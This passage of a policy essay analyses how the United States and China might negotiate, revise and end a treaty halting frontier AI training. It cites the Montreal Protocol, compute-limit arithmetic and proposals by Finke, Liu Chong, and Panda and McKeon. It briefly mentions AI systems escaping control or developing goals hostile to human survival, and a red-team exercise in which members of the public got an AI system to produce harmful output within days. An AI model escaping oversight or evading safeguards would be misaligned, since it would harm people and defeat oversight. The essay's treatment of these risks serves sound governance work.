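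This seems to contradict James Fearon, who found that states bargain harder when an agreement will last longer. But Fearon's model assumes each state already knows which deal it prefers, while Buchanan and Tullock argue that a longer agreement makes people less sure which deal is better for them. A longer halt agreement could therefore help or hurt, depending on how well each government can predict its own position.

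At present the governments can predict fairly well which country will be ahead. Suppose the seven-month American lead drifts at random, typically changing by three months over one year. Random changes partly cancel out, so a typical change would be six months over four years and nine months over nine years. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the chance that China would be ahead is about 1 percent after one year, 12 percent after four years and 22 percent after nine. The size of the drift is a guess, but on Epoch AI's figures the gap has not closed since 2023.

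An agreement about a threshold two years away would thus be between a probable winner and a probable loser. Uncertainty would help more if the threshold were ten years away, but few governments would spend political effort on a limit that distant, and people who fear AI want a halt much sooner.

Uncertainty may be greater in fields that nobody has measured in public, such as drones. Militaries presumably know more than they publish, but each still has to guess at the other's systems. The Outer Space Treaty is an encouraging case, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed its ban on claiming territory on the Moon in January 1967, two and a half years before the first landing, when neither could be sure of arriving first. But a lunar claim was worth little in practice, so uncertainty may not be why they agreed.

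Negotiators could also have each side contribute secret tests to a pool, from which the testing body would draw a few at random for each new model. Neither delegation could then tailor its arguments to a particular test, and neither country's companies could train for it. However, if one country's models do better on nine tests in ten, a random draw will usually still favor that country.

### Who may change the number

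A fixed compute threshold permits more capable models as training methods improve. If developers need a third as many FLOP each year to reach the same ability, the estimate that MIRI cites, the limit has to fall by about 9 percent a month to hold permitted models at the same level. If states revised the limit once a year, a developer could by the end of the year build models that would have taken three times the limit at the start. Revisions every two months would keep that figure to about 1.2 times. If a revision took 19 months, as the Novichok amendment did, it would reach almost six times.

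The United States and China would disagree about whether to lower the limit. MIRI's proposal would let owners keep their existing models. If the best American model had been trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed limit, and training efficiency tripled each year, a Chinese developer could lawfully match it under a fixed limit after a little over four years. Lowering the limit on schedule would prevent that for as long as the treaty lasted. Washington would therefore benefit from frequent revision, which it could defend on safety grounds, while Beijing would benefit from keeping the limit fixed.

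The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is the best-known model for revising limits without renegotiating a treaty. Its negotiators also started with self-serving definitions. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had already banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), so they proposed that everyone ban them. The European Community had capped its factories' capacity well above what they produced, and proposed that everyone cap capacity. The final text instead required each industrial country to cut its CFC production and consumption by a percentage of its own 1986 level, which neither side had already done.

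Members of the Montreal Protocol can speed up the cuts for chemicals already on its lists through an "adjustment," which a two-thirds majority can pass if attempts at consensus fail. The adjustment binds every member after six months without ratification, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Panels of scientists and engineers assess the evidence at least every four years. Under this procedure, the members moved from a 50 percent cut in CFCs to a complete phase-out by 2000, then brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996.

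An AI treaty could divide its terms in the same way. The parties could change a pass mark or a FLOP limit by adjustment, but could add a new capability to the list only by amendment. A government would then know which capabilities the treaty covered, and the parties could still update the numbers as the technology changed.

Control over the definition would depend on how the treaty counted votes. Under the original Montreal Protocol, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the world's consumption of the listed chemicals, which gave the largest users great influence. Since 1990 it has had to include a majority of developing members and a majority of the others, so neither group can overrule the other. If an AI treaty weighted votes by computing power, the United States could block any revision, and with a few allies might pass one. Requiring separate majorities from two groups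 of countries would protect China only if it could rely on its own group's votes.

Buchanan and Tullock described a trade-off in voting rules: requiring more members to agree lowers each member's risk of having a harmful decision imposed on it, but makes decisions take more time and effort. In a treaty between two rivals, only unanimity is realistic, so the important choice is what happens when they don't agree. If the limit stays the same by default, the state that gains from an outdated number can keep it by refusing any change. If the limit falls automatically unless both vote to stop it, the other state can let it fall by withholding its vote.

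Ozone was an easier case. Chemical companies had found substitutes for CFCs, and nobody thought that making refrigerants could give a country global dominance. Most members also wanted faster cuts. A proposal to tighten an AI threshold, by contrast, would hit one country's leading company harder than the other's, and both governments would know by how much.

### When a limit may rise again

A halt agreement also needs a way to end, because governments will hesitate to sign one that might last forever. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed treaties on nuclear, biological and naval arms, climate change and the ozone layer, and found none with exact criteria for ending the treaty. They mostly set out what happens when a state wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

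Precedent therefore offers negotiators little help with wording that says when AI has become safe enough. Finke graded several possible conditions for raising a compute limit. He asked among other things how accurately each would track the real risk and how easily everyone could verify that a party had met it. He also pointed out how interested parties could exploit them:

| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | How somebody could exploit it |
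|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed term runs out | Low | High | Developers prepare larger projects in advance and lobby against renewal |
| No AI incidents for some time | Medium | High | Somebody who wants the limits to stay causes an incident |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Companies work to satisfy the test and neglect its purpose |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | A state whose membership the treaty requires refuses to join |

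No condition scores high on both measures. Preparedness is the most accurate, but somebody has to decide how much preparedness is enough. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that raised its limit after the private test would have relied on safeguards that soon failed.

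A council of experts could make the judgment, but Finke warns that governments may not accept its view. One government might care most about mass unemployment and another about AI systems escaping control, and each could find the council too cautious or too lax. He therefore recommends deferring the question. The limits would apply from the start and end after five years. In the meantime, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing them, which the parties would have to agree to. If they failed to agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. If extraordinary events occurred, any party could withdraw on four months' notice.

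This arrangement removes one opportunity to bend the definition, because the two sides don't have to settle the conditions while they are still guessing about the effects of the limits. If Fearon is right, a short term should also make the first deal easier to reach. But it creates a deadline, and the state that would do better in an unrestricted race has less to lose if the agreement expires. On present figures that is the United States, whose leading laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as China's. It could refuse every proposed condition, decline to extend the agreement, and resume large training runs.

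Finke based the four-month notice period on how quickly an outsider could catch up. The fastest frontier data center so far took about that long to build, and he wanted members to have time to respond if a state outside the treaty began building one. He would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside state could realistically build frontier AI. The notice period gives less protection between the two main members, because a country with enough chips could plan its next model during those months and start training the day they ended. Withdrawal clauses also rely on the withdrawing state's own judgment. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 under an "extraordinary events" clause, and many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty still don't recognize North Korea's 2003 withdrawal.

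### Graded responses in place of one red line

On September 28, three days after the Washington summit, Liu Chong published an article on what the new US-China AI dialogue should do. He directs a center for science, technology and strategy at CICIR, which has ties to China's Ministry of State Security. According to Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI*, a Vietnamese report based on the South China Morning Post, Liu argued that AI develops too fast for anyone to draw a fixed line between safe and unsafe, so the two countries should set up a system that tracks changes in risk and sets a response for each level.

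Liu still wants the two sides to define what degree of autonomy makes a model dangerous, which kinds of behavior count as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training. They would not have to adopt the same AI policies or share model parameters and core technology. He wants a minimal framework that would keep working even if the rivalry got worse.

Replacing a single halt threshold with several graded ones would reduce what a state gains by bending a definition. Suppose a full halt would set a state's program back 12 months. If the treaty has one threshold, a delegation that moves it just enough to spare its own developer avoids the whole delay. If the treaty has four thresholds, each adding three months of delay, the same small change avoids only three months. Each delegation would have less reason to fight over any one threshold, and might settle sooner.

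On the other hand, governments would have four lines to fight over. Officials would also have to judge repeatedly whether the risk had risen, and a government that expected to lose from the next step could always ask for more evidence. Such a system could run for years without anyone having to stop. That would suit a country that is behind and wants time to catch up, as well as an American administration that opposes AI regulation in principle. This may be the proposal's best chance of being adopted, but also its main weakness as a halt.

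Liu also says American companies should voluntarily disclose more information, because most leading American models are closed and outsiders can't easily judge their risks. Choi adds in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a Korean report on the same article, that CICIR does not want a few leading companies to decide the direction of AI governance.

The case for American companies going first depends on what should be disclosed. Chinese companies publish more of their models. But American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 companies and found that 60 percent of the American ones, and none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on their products' new risks. The publisher, an American national security group, may have chosen the measure that makes American firms look better, just as Liu chose the one that makes Chinese firms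 look better. A rule that required every company above a certain size to report the same facts on the same day would favor neither. Under a national halt, though, American companies would still have more to lose from honest reports, because the reports would show how close each model was to the threshold.

### Technical work before political talks

In *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026), nuclear weapons analyst Ankit Panda and James McKeon urge AI researchers to prepare technical work now, "even if the political opportunity seems unlikely." They call definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)" and propose an exchange between verification experts.

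They also point out that people who compare AI with nuclear weapons tend to confuse two kinds of inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that material in a country's civilian program does not go into bombs, while arms control inspectors check whether one state is keeping a promise to another. Each kind needs its own definition. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity," which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount needed to make a bomb, allowing for waste. Some weapons specialists consider the figure too high, but the IAEA uses the same one for every state it inspects. A halt between rivals is an arms control agreement, so a definition borrowed from the IAEA would measure what a company possesses and might not cover what a government had promised.

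The history of the nuclear test ban gives Panda and McKeon some support. In 1976 governments in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to study how to detect nuclear tests from seismic signals. For almost two decades, while a comprehensive ban looked remote, the group developed methods and ran trials in which stations around the world exchanged data. When negotiations opened in 1994, much of the technical basis for the monitoring network already existed. The technical work did not settle which explosions to ban, and diplomats argued about that for two years.

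Some of this preparation has begun for AI. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), report that the center and Brookings have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security since October 2019. Each side has published three reports on AI terms. Another CISS article suggests that such dialogues could work out the definition and scope of wider commitments to human control over weapons before the governments take them up. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) similarly says that the official talks should begin by building a common understanding and leave specific outcomes for later.

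Specialists who write the definitions may also end up deciding how much risk is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that technologists have already taken over this decision for AI and set the thresholds themselves, against long-established practice, because legislatures and the public never made it. The experts who know most about leading models also often work for the companies that a halt would stop. Specialists can say how reliably a test predicts a successful attack, but how many successful attacks a country should tolerate is a political question.

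Technical preparation also reduces governments' uncertainty about whom a definition will favor. Better tests let each government calculate more precisely who will cross a threshold first, so each will bargain harder. Specialists could limit this effect by fixing the scoring rules before they run both countries' models, but it is already late to do so because many results are public.

Panda and McKeon write that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political, and they expect the same for AI. The politics have moved a little. On November 20, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), though China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. On November 16, an article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, included a warning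 that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The article did not call for slowing down, and some may read it as only the journal's opinion. Some Chinese readers also take "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "intelligence burst," so the experts could start by agreeing on a translation.
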